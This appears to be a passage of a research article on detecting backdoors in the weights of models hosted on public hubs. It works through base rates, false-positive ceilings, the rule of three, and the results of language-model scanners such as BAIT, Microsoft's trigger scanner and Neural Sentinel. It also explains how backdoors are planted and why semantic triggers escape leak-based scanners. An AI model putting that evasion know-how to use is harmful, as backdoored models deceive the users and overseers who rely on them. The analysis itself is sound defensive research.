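A detector with a lower FPR reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. If the true FPR were 0.1% and we assumed 0.09%, the estimated prevalence would be about 1 in 8,300, still 12 times too high. Errors in the TPR matter much less. If the detector caught only 45% of backdoored models and we believed it caught 90%, the estimate would be about half the true value, provided we had the FPR right. An error of a factor of two is acceptable when the prevalence could plausibly be anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000.

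Reviewers can estimate prevalence without knowing the FPR by investigating the flagged models to establish which are really backdoored. The prevalence is roughly the number of confirmed backdoors divided by *N* · TPR, where *N* is the number of models scanned. In the example, they would confirm about 30 backdoors, and 30 / (3.27 million × 0.9) is about 1 in 100,000. This requires a reliable way to confirm a backdoor, such as finding a trigger that works. It also takes a lot of work, since only about one flag in 5,600 would be real. Reviewers who checked a random 1,000 of the flags would most likely find no backdoors, and could not then tell whether the hub had 33 backdoored repositories or none.

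The method also depends on a TPR measured on other backdoors. If attackers on the hub use a technique that the detector always misses, there will be no confirmed cases, however common backdoors are. Researchers could check the TPR by adding harmless backdoored models to the scan, but only for the kinds of backdoor they had thought of.

### Four assumed prevalences

Since there is no usable estimate, the calculations in the following sections use four assumed scenarios, chosen to cover a wide range. The unit is the repository, and a repository counts as backdoored only if its weights contain an undisclosed backdoor.

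| Assumed prevalence | Backdoored repositories in 3.27 million | One way it could arise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,270 | Thousands of derivatives inherit a backdoor from a popular model |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 327 | An attacker uses automated accounts to upload several hundred models |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 33 | Users copy one backdoored fine-tune a few dozen times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 | A few people each upload a single backdoored model |

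The two lower figures seem more plausible, because confirmed cases are lacking and criminals have easier options. The highest would probably require a major compromise that had gone unnoticed, but not many attackers. Backdoors in fewer than 2% of Qwen's derivatives would be enough to reach it. Prevalence could also rise quickly, because 3,270 repositories is little more than the hub now gains in a day.

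## What would a competition-grade detector flag on a whole hub?

We also need a TPR and an FPR to work out what a scan would flag in the four scenarios, but the competitions mostly published AUCs. NIST's TrojAI leaderboard lists each submission's cross-entropy, AUC and Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities), but not its TPR or FPR. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which tests a weight-analysis detector on models from both competitions, also reports AUC and cross-entropy rather than TPR and FPR.

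We can't get these rates from an AUC without assuming something about how the scores are distributed. The winning AUC in the 2022 challenge is consistent with flagging anywhere from 0.2% to 10% of clean models to catch every backdoor. Among 3 million models, that would be 6,000 to 300,000 false alarms.

### From AUC to an operating point

We assume, as is common, that the scores of clean models and of backdoored models each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the same spread. Real detectors may not behave like this, but the assumption simplifies the calculation, and we can check it afterwards against some measured results.

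We can measure scores in standard deviations and set the average clean score to 0. The average backdoored score, *d*, is then the distance between the two groups' averages. Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below *x*.

The AUC is the chance that a random backdoored model outscores a random clean one. The difference between their two scores is also normal, with mean *d*. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The chance that the difference is positive is therefore

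AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

For an AUC of 0.99, *d* / √2 has to be 2.33, so *d* is 3.29.

Next we choose a threshold *z*. The FPR is the share of clean scores above *z*, so *z* is the point with a share of 1 − FPR below it. For an FPR of 0.1%, *z* is 3.09. The TPR is the share of backdoored scores above the same threshold:

TPR = Φ(*d* − *z*)

With an AUC of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.1%, this gives a TPR of Φ(3.29 − 3.09) = Φ(0.20), or 58%. The table gives the TPR for three AUCs in the range that good TrojAI detectors reached.

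| AUC | TPR at FPR 1% | TPR at FPR 0.1% | TPR at FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.97 | 63% | 33% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 33% |

These rates can be low even when the AUC is high because the AUC averages the TPR over every FPR from 0% to 100%. FPRs below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of that range, so a detector can do badly there with almost no effect on its AUC. For the same reason, AUCs of 0.95 and 0.99 look similar, even though the detector with the higher AUC catches four times as many backdoors at an FPR of 0.01%.

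### Scanning three million models

Some of the hub's 3.27 million repositories hold nothing a detector could score, so 3 million models is a reasonable round number for a full scan. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, 30 of these models are backdoored and 2,999,970 are clean.

With an FPR of 1%, a detector flags about 30,000 of the clean models. If its AUC is 0.99, its TPR is 83%, so it also flags 25 of the 30 backdoored ones. Raising the threshold reduces both numbers:

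| FPR | Backdoored models found (of 30) | False alarms | False alarms per backdoor found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 30,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 17 | 3,000 | 170 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 300 | 30 |

With each tenfold cut in the FPR, the detector raises 90% fewer false alarms but misses seven or eight more backdoored models. A detector with an AUC of 0.95 would raise the same number of false alarms at each FPR but find only 15, 7 and 2 of the backdoored models.

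The number of false alarms barely changes with prevalence, because nearly all the models are clean in every scenario. The number of real alarms is proportional to prevalence. The next table gives the precision in all four scenarios for the detector with an AUC of 0.99.

| Prevalence | Backdoored models in 3 million | Precision at FPR 1% | Precision at FPR 0.1% | Precision at FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
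| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7.7% | 37% | 77% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 0.83% | 5.5% | 25% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 0.083% | 0.58% | 3.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 | 0.0083% | 0.058% | 0.33% |

On a test set where half the models are backdoored, the same detector would have a precision of 99% at an FPR of 1%. On the hub, most of its alarms would be real only at the highest prevalence and the strictest threshold, and even then it would miss about 2,000 of the 3,000 backdoored models.

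The alarms are still informative. With an FPR of 0.01%, the detector is more than 3,000 times as likely to flag a backdoored model as a clean one. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, it reduces 3 million models to a list of about 310 that contains a third of the backdoored ones. Whether that list is worth having depends on how much work it takes to check each model, and on whether a second test could do most of the checking.

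Small improvements in AUC matter a great deal when the AUC is already close to 1. At an FPR of 1 in 100,000, a detector would raise 30 false alarms on the hub. It would find 5 of the 30 backdoored models with an AUC of 0.99, and 23 with the 2022 winner's AUC of 0.9998. More than two in five of the winner's alarms would then be real. That would be good enough for a full scan if the winner's scores were normally distributed and it worked equally well on the hub's models, but it achieved its AUC on a test set of only 1,000 small image classifiers.

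### The false positive rate a hub would need

We can also work backwards from the precision we want. Half the alarms are real when the detector flags as many backdoored models as clean ones, which means that *p* · TPR = (1 − *p*) · FPR. Solving for the FPR gives

FPR = *p* · TPR / (1 − *p*)

When backdoors are rare, 1 − *p* is almost 1, so the required FPR is roughly the prevalence times the TPR. Even a detector that catches every backdoor needs an FPR no higher than about the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 and a TPR of 80%, the FPR would have to be 1 in 125,000, which would give 24 real alarms and 24 false ones. If reviewers accepted one real alarm in ten, the FPR could be nine times as high, or about 1 in 14,000.

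Raising a detector's threshold to lower its FPR also lowers the TPR in this formula, which makes the required FPR lower still. The table shows where the detector with an AUC of 0.99 would reach a precision of 50%, again assuming normal scores.

| Prevalence | FPR at which half the alarms are real | TPR at that FPR | Backdoored models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 1,500 of 3,000 |
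| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 48,000 | 21% | 63 of 300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.7 million | 6% | about 2 of 30 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 98 million | 1% | probably none of 3 |

At the two lower prevalences, the detector reaches the target only by flagging almost nothing. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a detector would need an AUC of about 0.9999 to catch 80% of the backdoors with 50% precision.

Computer security researchers have dealt with the same problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies Bayes' theorem to programs that search a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. Its example is a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. If there are two attempted intrusions a day and each affects ten records, the prevalence is 2 in 100,000.

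Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same FPR but a more realistic TPR of 70%, 58% of alarms would be real. Treating every ten records as one event, Axelsson calculated that an FPR of 1 in 1,000 would give the site 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%. Changes in the TPR made little difference by comparison, so he concluded that the FPR is what limits such a detector's usefulness.

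A year later, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson compared this requirement with the most favorable published test results. Several detectors had FPRs between 10 and 1,000 times too high. A few of the best came close to the requirement, but he doubted their results would hold elsewhere. In one large evaluation, the detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were unfamiliar, but their FPRs did not rise. Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the ordinary traffic.

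His numbers apply to a model hub almost unchanged. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, half what he assumed, a detector with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 1 in 100,000 would find 21 backdoored models and raise 30 false alarms.

### Why a 99% probability can mean 0.1%

TrojAI's detectors reported the probability that a model was backdoored. If a team calibrated its detector on a test set in which half the models were backdoored, its probabilities are right only for collections with that same proportion, so a reported 99% may not mean near-certainty in other collections.

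We can correct it by using odds. In a balanced collection, the odds before the scan are 1 to 1, so a reported probability of 99% means that this score is 99 times as common among backdoored models as among clean ones. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the odds before the scan are 1 to 99,999. Multiplying them by 99 gives 99 to 99,999, or a probability of about 0.1%. In general, if the reported probability is *q*, then

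corrected probability = *p* · *q* / (*p* · *q* + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *q*))

A detector's 99% probability that a model is backdoored falls to 9% when adjusted for a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, to 1% at 1 in 10,000 and to 0.01% at 1 in 1,000,000. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the detector would have to output 99.999% for a model on the hub to have an even chance of being backdoored.

Many competition detectors could never do that, because their teams had capped the probabilities. The two-valued submission from TrojAI's PDF round never went above 92%, which corresponds to about a 1 in 8,700 chance of a backdoor when 1 model in 100,000 has one. Its probable error rates, including an FPR of 8.3%, give nearly the same figure. It would flag all 30 backdoored models and 250,000 clean ones, so about 1 alarm in 8,300 would be real.

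The correction leaves the models in the same order, but reviewers can use it to judge how likely they are to find a backdoor at each point on the list and decide where to stop. It requires an estimate of the prevalence and assumes that clean and backdoored models get the same range of scores on the hub as they did in the test.

### How much depends on the normal assumption?

An FPR of 0.01% means 300 false alarms in 3 million models, whether or not the distributions are normal. If 1 in 100,000 models is backdoored, even a detector that caught all 30 would have a precision of 9% at that FPR.

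The number of backdoors found does depend strongly on the assumption. If the standard deviation of the backdoored scores is *s* times that of the clean ones, the formulas become AUC = Φ(*d* / √(1 + *s*²)) and TPR = Φ((*d* − *z*) / *s*). The table compares three detectors that all have an AUC of 0.99.

| FPR | TPR if clean scores are twice as spread out | TPR if the spread is equal | TPR if backdoored scores are twice as spread out |
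|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | 83% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 58% | 85% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 33% | 77% |

Heavy tails, where extreme scores are more common than in a normal distribution, have a similar effect. If the clean scores have a heavy upper tail, a given FPR requires a higher threshold, so the detector finds fewer backdoors than in the earlier tables. It finds more if the backdoored scores have a heavy upper tail.

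Clean models' scores could realistically have a heavy tail. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often learn backdoor-like weaknesses by accident, which the researchers call natural trojans. Suppose one clean model in 200 has a natural trojan that the detector cannot tell from a real backdoor, and the detector has an AUC of 0.99 on all the others. Its overall AUC drops only to 0.988, but its TPR falls from 58% to 20% at an FPR of 0.1%, and from 33% to 2% at an FPR of 0.01%.

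No threshold, however high, solves this problem, because the detector can be at most 200 times as likely to flag a backdoored model as a clean one. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, at most about 1 alarm in 500 would be real. The figure of one in 200 is invented, but a test with 100 clean models could easily miss a group of that size.

Some evidence suggests that clean scores can spread out in this way. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) built a detector that compares a fine-tuned image classifier with its trusted earlier version. They used a theoretical distribution to set a threshold that should flag 0.1% of clean models. The detector flagged none of 40 clean models after one round of fine-tuning, but 6 of the 40 (15%) after another clean round. This is probably because the models had drifted further from the reference version, so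 heavy tails are not the whole explanation, but the effect on a scan would be the same. At that rate, three million clean models would produce 450,000 false alarms instead of the intended 3,000.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a milder case. The threshold for its weight-analysis detector was the highest score of any clean model in a held-out group. Two of six other clean models scored 5% and 6% above it, apparently because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms without losing any detections of backdoored models, so some heavy tails can be fixed once someone notices them.

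Few papers report measured operating points, but *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives several. Its detector scans LoRAs, a common type of adapter, made for image generators. The detector's AUC was 0.96 on a test set of 840 backdoored LoRAs and 840 popular ones from public sites. We can compare its TPR at three thresholds with the TPR that the normal assumption predicts from that AUC.

| Measured FPR | Measured TPR | TPR predicted from the AUC |
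|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 97% | 92% |
| 11.0% | 97% | 89% |
| 5.2% | 84% | 80% |

The detector did somewhat better than predicted, so the assumption was slightly pessimistic here. However, the measured TPR fell by 12 points between the last two thresholds, compared with a predicted fall of 9. A hub would also need far lower FPRs than these, since an FPR of 5.2% would mean 157,000 false alarms in 3 million models.

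The scoring method also keeps this detector from reaching a very low FPR. A LoRA's score is its percentile among at most 200 clean reference LoRAs, and every LoRA that outranks all of them gets the same top score. A new clean LoRA has at least a 1 in 201 chance of getting that score. Unless Liu and Zhang used more references or a different score, the FPR could not go below about 0.5%, or 15,000 false alarms on the hub.

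Several TrojAI detectors had even coarser scores. Reese and colleagues examined 17 of the better submissions to the third round, which had 288 test models. Five of these detectors gave at most three different values, and nine gave between 5 and 11. If some clean models receive the highest value, no threshold can separate them from the backdoored models that also receive it. Axelsson points out that acting on a random selection of the alarms always lowers the FPR, but lowers the TPR in the same proportion. If reviewers checked a random 1% of the PDF detector's 250,000 alarms, they would examine only 2,500 models, but would probably find no backdoors among them.

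For some detectors, the normal assumption may be much too pessimistic. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that gets a language model to reproduce memorised training text and searches that text for possible triggers. It then scores each candidate from 0 to 1 by how much it changes the model's answers, and raises an alarm above 0.5. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produced a fixed response. The other five scored close to 0 because the scanner had not found a working trigger.

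Scores like these form two separate clusters rather than a single bell curve. If the five missed models had tied with all the clean ones at 0, the AUC would be 0.94. Assuming normally distributed scores, that AUC implies a TPR of 18% at an FPR of 0.1%, but the scanner might catch 88% with hardly any false alarms. A detector that has to demonstrate a working trigger could therefore suit a hub better than one with a higher AUC.

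Bullwinkel and colleagues reported no false alarms, but they tested only 13 clean models. A scanner with an FPR of 5% would pass that test about half the time, and on the hub it would flag 150,000 clean models.

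## How low a false positive rate has any test been able to show?

Other scanners besides Microsoft's have also been tested on too few clean models. A hub might need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. A test on a few hundred clean models can't show that a detector meets that rate, even if it flags none of them, because a far worse detector would often flag none either.

### The rule of three

If a detector has a false positive rate (FPR) of *F*, the chance that it raises no alarms on *n* independent clean models is (1 − *F*)^*n*. For 100 models, that chance is about 5% if the FPR is 3%, and 37% if it is 1%. A perfect record on 100 clean models is therefore good evidence against an FPR above 3%, but it does little to distinguish an FPR of 1% from zero.

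The usual convention is to report the highest rate that would still give a perfect record 5% of the time:

(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05, so *F* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *F*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *F* is small, ln(1 − *F*) is close to −*F*, so

*F* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a test produces no false alarms on *n* clean models, we can be 95% confident that the FPR is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation is too high for very small tests, which need the exact formula. With one, two or three false alarms, the 3 becomes 4.7, 6.3 or 7.8.

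The result is an upper bound on the FPR, so the true rate may be much lower. But anyone planning to scan 3 million models has to allow for a rate close to that bound.

### What the competitions could have shown

The table applies the exact formula to the competitions' test sets, assuming that half of each set was clean and that a detector flagged none of the clean models. The last column shows how many false alarms a scan of 3 million models could produce if the false positive rate were at the ceiling.

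| Test | Clean models | Ceiling on the FPR | False alarms in 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, text generation, April 2024 | 6 | 39% | 1.2 million |
| TrojAI, instruction-following, October 2024 | 68 | 4.3% | 130,000 |
| TrojAI's largest test set, March 2021 | 252 | 1.2% | 35,000 |
| 2022 challenge, final round | 500 | 0.6% | 18,000 |
| Every model in TrojAI's rounds | 9,632 | 0.03% | 930 |
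| Size needed to show 0.001% | 300,000 | 0.001% | 30 |

By July 2024, detectors from four teams had reached an AUC of 1.00 on the set in the first row, according to Reese and colleagues. That set has six clean models, so a detector that wrongly flags a third of all clean models would still have a 9% chance of flagging none of them.

Even 39% may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes the models are independent. NIST made all 12 models from Llama 2 7B, half by full fine-tuning and half with LoRA. The six clean models are therefore more like repeated measurements of one model than like six models picked at random from a hub.

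The 252 clean models come from a round on sentiment classification, which had 504 test models and 504 more in a secret holdout set. A perfect record on both sets would have lowered the ceiling to 0.6%. In the final round of the 2022 challenge, two teams scored 100% on 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them clean. That result gives the lowest ceiling of any perfect score in the two competitions, but the ceiling is still about 600 times the rate a hub might need.

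The fifth row is hypothetical, since TrojAI's models did many different tasks and no single detector scanned them all. Even if a detector had raised no false alarms on any clean model the programme produced, that result would still be consistent with 930 false alarms on the hub. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the hub would contain 30 backdoored models.

Training 300,000 clean models for a test is not practical. TrojAI's simpler models needed 5 to 10 processor-hours each, so training that many would take 1.5 to 3 million processor-hours. To be likely to pass, the detector would also need a true FPR well below the 0.001% target. At exactly 0.001%, it would have only a 5% chance of scanning all 300,000 models without a false alarm, compared with 74% at 0.0001%.

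### Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores

An AUC of 1.00 means that some threshold separates the backdoored models from the clean ones, but finding that threshold may have required seeing the scores first.

If we put the threshold just above the highest-scoring clean model in the test, the measured FPR is zero for any detector, even one that guesses at random. The expected FPR on new clean models is 1/(*n* + 1), the chance that a new clean model scores higher than all *n* in the test. That is 14% with six clean models and 0.4% with 252. The rule-of-three ceiling still applies to a threshold chosen this way, as long as nobody adjusted the scoring method to suit the same models. The weight-analysis detector from the previous section had a threshold of this kind, and it flagged two of the next six clean models.

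The ceiling doesn't hold when developers try many versions of a detector and report the best. A detector with an FPR of 1% has an 8% chance of producing no false positives on 252 clean models. If a team tried 30 versions, each with this FPR and with independent errors, the chance that at least one would produce no false positives is 92%. Real versions resemble each other, so the effect would be smaller. TrojAI's secret holdout sets were meant to catch this kind of tuning.

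### What recent language-model scanners have shown

Scanners for language models have improved quickly since 2024, but researchers still test them on few clean models. The table gives results for three scanners that label each model as clean or backdoored. The ceilings on the false positive rate come from the exact formula when a test had no false alarms, and from its equivalent when there were some.

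| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Ceiling on the FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, fixed-response backdoors | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| BAIT, in its developers' tests | 76 of 77 (99%) | 1 of 73 | 6.3% |
| Neural Sentinel, "backdoored" verdicts only | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 of 17 | 16% |
| Neural Sentinel, "suspicious" verdicts included | 5 of 5 (100%) | 17 of 17 | 100% |

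Microsoft's scanner, from Bullwinkel and colleagues, first gets a model to reproduce memorised training text by giving it only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and letting it continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings, then looks for fragments that recur in the output and tries short sequences from them as triggers. It ranks a sequence highly if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, if the output becomes more predictable and if the answer differs from the usual one. Finally, it places each of the ten best candidates before 24 simple questions and measures how much more alike the answers become.

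Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that false alarms are unlikely because a candidate phrase counts only if it greatly changes the model's behaviour. This is a good reason to expect a low FPR, but one of the 13 clean models came close to the alarm threshold. When questions to Llama-2-13b-chat followed the words "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", its answers became unusually similar. A full scan of the hub would test 30 million candidates, ten for each model, so some harmless phrases would probably cross the threshold. Microsoft describes the scanner's FPR as low. The result for the 13 clean models is consistent with that, but also with an FPR of 20%.

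The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It used a different score for these, the increase in vulnerable code, but the published clean-model scores cover only the fixed-response test.

The TPR may not carry over to other backdoors either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model they had backdoored. Only one of 512 generations was related to the backdoor. By contrast, in the fixed-response models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family.

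The difference probably comes from how the two teams made their backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the same trigger phrase in half of the training examples for the fixed-response task. Haselhorst and colleagues used about 5%, and their triggers depend on what a prompt means. One model answers with a Voldemort quotation when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Such a model has no fixed phrase to memorise, so a scanner that searches leaked text may have nothing to find.

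**BAIT**, Purdue's scanner, has the largest clean sample in the table, at 73 of the 150 open-weight models tested. Its published precision and recall imply one false alarm and one missed backdoor at the threshold of 0.9. The false alarm was on a clean version of Mistral-7B. The measured FPR is 1.4%, but the clean models came from only about ten base models, so the ceiling of 6.3% is again somewhat too low.

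When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own backdoored models, it detected 92% in one model family, 77% in another and 43% in a third. In a fourth, it did not finish within 24 hours. BAIT also often scored some other string higher than the real hidden response, so a second language model had to judge which strings looked suspicious.

The comparison covers detection rates but not false alarms. Innocent strings that score highly are a likely source of false alarms. For instance, a clean model may have learned a standard refusal or disclaimer, which BAIT could mistake for a hidden response.

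*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes **Neural Sentinel**, a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence, including unusual weights, a search for trigger tokens and inspection of the model's outputs. It can compare a model with a trusted original but does not require one. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious".

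The FPR therefore depends on which labels trigger a review. If only "backdoored" does, there were no false alarms. If "suspicious" does too, every clean model was a false alarm, and we can be 95% confident that the FPR is above 83%. Tanveer also refined the classification rule on the same 22 models, so even the 16% ceiling may be too low. He presents the scanner as a tool for investigating models and does not claim it can certify them as clean.

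**Activation-matched finetuning.** Haselhorst and colleagues' detector ranks prompts, so it has no FPR for whole models. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts. The groups on which the models differ most give an auditor clues about the hidden behaviour.

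They tried this on eight backdoored models, including four made by other researchers. In every case, the difference on the real trigger was between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for benign prompts. On a hub, however, nobody would know which prompts to check. The top 5% of the 518 groups always contains about 26 groups, whether or not the model has a backdoor, so their presence cannot serve as an alarm.

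A stricter threshold might work, but it would need testing on clean models. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary public release, differed from its imitation by 5 standard deviations on politically sensitive questions about China, not far below the weakest of the eight backdoors. Scanning a hub this way would also take a lot of compute, since the method requires fine-tuning a full reference model for every suspect model.

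**Models taken from hubs.** Most of the hub models in these tests are backdoored, so they provide evidence about the TPR. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two from Hugging Face, and their scanner found both. Two of the models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested come from ETH Zurich's labelled collection. TokenScanner, the adapter scanner from the previous section, was tested on a much larger clean sample of 840 public LoRAs. It flagged about 44 of them even at its strictest published threshold. If it had flagged none, the test would have put the FPR below 0.36%.

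Combining the scanners' results does not help much. Microsoft, Purdue and Tanveer used 103 clean models in total. If a single scanner had flagged none of these, its FPR could still be 2.9%, which would mean 86,000 false alarms on the hub.

### Can the scores themselves show more?

The rule of three uses only the number of alarms. If every clean model scores far below the threshold, the size of that gap seems informative too. We could fit a curve to the clean scores and calculate how often a clean model would reach the threshold. With a few hundred models, this might give a rate of one in a million.

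But such a calculation depends on the shape of the curve where there are no data. Pasini and colleagues used a theoretical threshold that failed after a second round of fine-tuning, which is a reason to be wary of relying on the calculation. A test can also miss a small group of clean models with natural trojans. If one clean model in 1,000 has a natural trojan, a test with 252 clean models has a 78% chance of including none of them, and the fitted curve would then describe only clean models without natural trojans.

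Extrapolation is still useful for comparing detectors, and a wide gap is more encouraging than a narrow one. But for false positive rates as low as 1 in 100,000, there seems to be no good substitute for scanning a very large number of models.

### A test on the hub itself

The hub already holds millions of trained models. Researchers could choose a detector and a threshold, scan a random sample of these models and investigate everything the detector flagged. They could also add some backdoored models of their own to find out how many of those the detector catches.

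We can put an upper limit on the FPR even though nobody knows which models in the sample are clean. The flag rate is an average of the TPR and the FPR, weighted by prevalence. For any detector better than guessing, the TPR is higher than the FPR, so the FPR cannot be higher than the flag rate. If such a detector flagged none of 300,000 randomly chosen models, its FPR would be below 0.001% with 95% confidence, even if some of those models had backdoors.

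The planted models are necessary because a detector that never flags anything would otherwise pass this test. They should be made from ordinary hub models, in the same file formats and sizes as the rest of the sample. For each one, the researchers should also fine-tune a clean model with the same software and settings. If the detector flags these too, it is reacting to how the researchers trained their models and not to the backdoors. The researchers can add the planted models to the list of files to scan without uploading them to the public hub. Reviewers should not know which flagged models are planted.

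Suppose the researchers scan 300,000 hub models and 200 models with planted backdoors. The detector flags 12 of the hub models and 160 of the planted ones, so its TPR on the planted models is 80%, plus or minus about six points. Reviewers find a working trigger in two of the 12 hub models. If we count the other ten as false alarms, the measured FPR is 0.0033%, with a ceiling of 0.0057%. A scan of 3 million models would then produce about 100 false alarms, and probably no more than 170.

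The planted models also test the reviewers. If the reviewers found working triggers in only 120 of the 160 flagged planted models, they would be missing a quarter of the real backdoors that reached them. The two confirmed backdoors on the hub would then suggest that two or three of the 12 alarms there were real.

A test of this size would be expensive but not unreasonable. BAIT averaged about 13 minutes per model in its developers' tests. At that speed, scanning 300,000 models would take 66,000 machine-hours, a small fraction of what training that many would take. Scanning 30,000 would take about 6,600 hours and could show an FPR of 0.01%, still 60 times lower than the best upper bound from the competitions. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test like this for backdoors in weights.

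Undisclosed backdoors in the sample would make the detector look worse than it is. With a TPR of 80% and reviewers who could confirm nothing, they would add the following to the apparent FPR:

| Prevalence on the hub | Expected backdoored models in 300,000 | Added to the apparent FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 0.08 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.008 points |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 0.0008 points |
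| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 0.00008 points |

At the two higher prevalences, even a detector that never flagged a clean model would appear to miss a target of 0.001%. The researchers would have to confirm most of the real backdoors to show that it met the target. Failing to find a trigger does not prove a model is clean, so some alarms would remain unresolved. Counting these as false alarms keeps the ceiling valid but may make it too high.

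Related models are less of a problem here than in a laboratory test, because a random sample of repositories contains model families in roughly the same proportions as the hub. If the detector wrongly flags many Qwen derivatives, the measured FPR will reflect this, since Qwen derivatives make up about 5% of both the sample and the hub. The estimate is therefore valid for the hub on the day of the sample, even though the models are not independent.

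A measured false positive rate may not stay valid for long. If a developer releases a new base model that the detector mistakes for a backdoored one, users may upload thousands of derivatives within months, and each could produce a false alarm. Researchers would have to repeat the test with new uploads, or at least scan each major base model when it comes out. The measured true positive rate would apply only to the kinds of backdoor the researchers planted.

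## Do benchmark error rates hold for models people actually release?

Without a test on the hub itself, anyone planning a scan has to use error rates from the benchmarks. Those rates were measured on models that a test team built and selected for the purpose. Models on a hub haven't been selected this way, and both the false positive rate (FPR) and the true positive rate (TPR) could be worse on them.

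### What sets off a false alarm

Reese and colleagues describe several reasons why TrojAI's detectors flagged clean models. A badly trained network may consistently mistake one class for another, which looks much like a backdoor that turns the first class into the second. A network can also be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training to make it fail. If the same small patch fools the network on many images, a trigger-inversion detector may find that patch and report a trigger. Finally, a network may have learned a shortcut from its training data, such as treating a grassy background as evidence of a cow. Such shortcuts are a common source of natural trojans.

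*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from TrojAI's second round. A clean network had to distinguish two artificial traffic signs, both blue octagons, that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. The detector searched for a patch that would turn one sign into the other and found one that resembled the second sign's symbol. The patch was as small as a planted trigger, so the detector reported a backdoor.

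Up to 40% of the round's 552 clean models had natural trojans that were hard to tell from planted ones. The planted triggers covered 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a detector had to accept large patches to find the largest triggers. With a patch size limit of 3,200 pixels, the scanner that Liu and colleagues studied could flag more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

Their solution was a filter that compares the internal features the suspected trigger activates with those that normally separate the two classes. If the two sets largely match, the filter treats the trigger as natural. It removed 78% to 100% of the scanner's false alarms, but increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%. This was a large improvement for a competition, but a hub would need a much larger one. If a scanner flagged 40% of clean models and a filter removed 99% of those alarms, the FPR would still be 0.4%, or 12,000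 false alarms in 3 million models.

Many detectors misclassified the same clean models. Reese and colleagues took the best detector from each reasonably successful team in the first 12 rounds and looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors got wrong. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine rounds and 1% to 3% in the other three, for a total of 126 of 1,730, or about 7%. Because different teams made the same mistakes, the cause probably lies partly in the models themselves. The same share of 3 million models would be almost 220,000, although a stricter threshold than the 50% used in this analysis would flag fewer.

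Unlike TrojAI's test team, a hub does not require its models to be accurate and robust. People upload half-trained checkpoints, failed experiments and classifiers trained on very little data. A detector would therefore probably have a higher FPR on a hub than in TrojAI, although no published test appears to compare the two.

The March 2024 TrojAI round offers some evidence that detectors raise more false alarms on clean models that make more errors. The scanned models were classifiers that label network traffic as malicious or harmless. The three detectors in the analysis correctly cleared clean classifiers 94% of the time when the classifiers mislabelled less than 7.2% of harmless traffic as malicious, but only 56% of the time when they mislabelled more. The 56% figure is very uncertain because it comes from just 18 verdicts.

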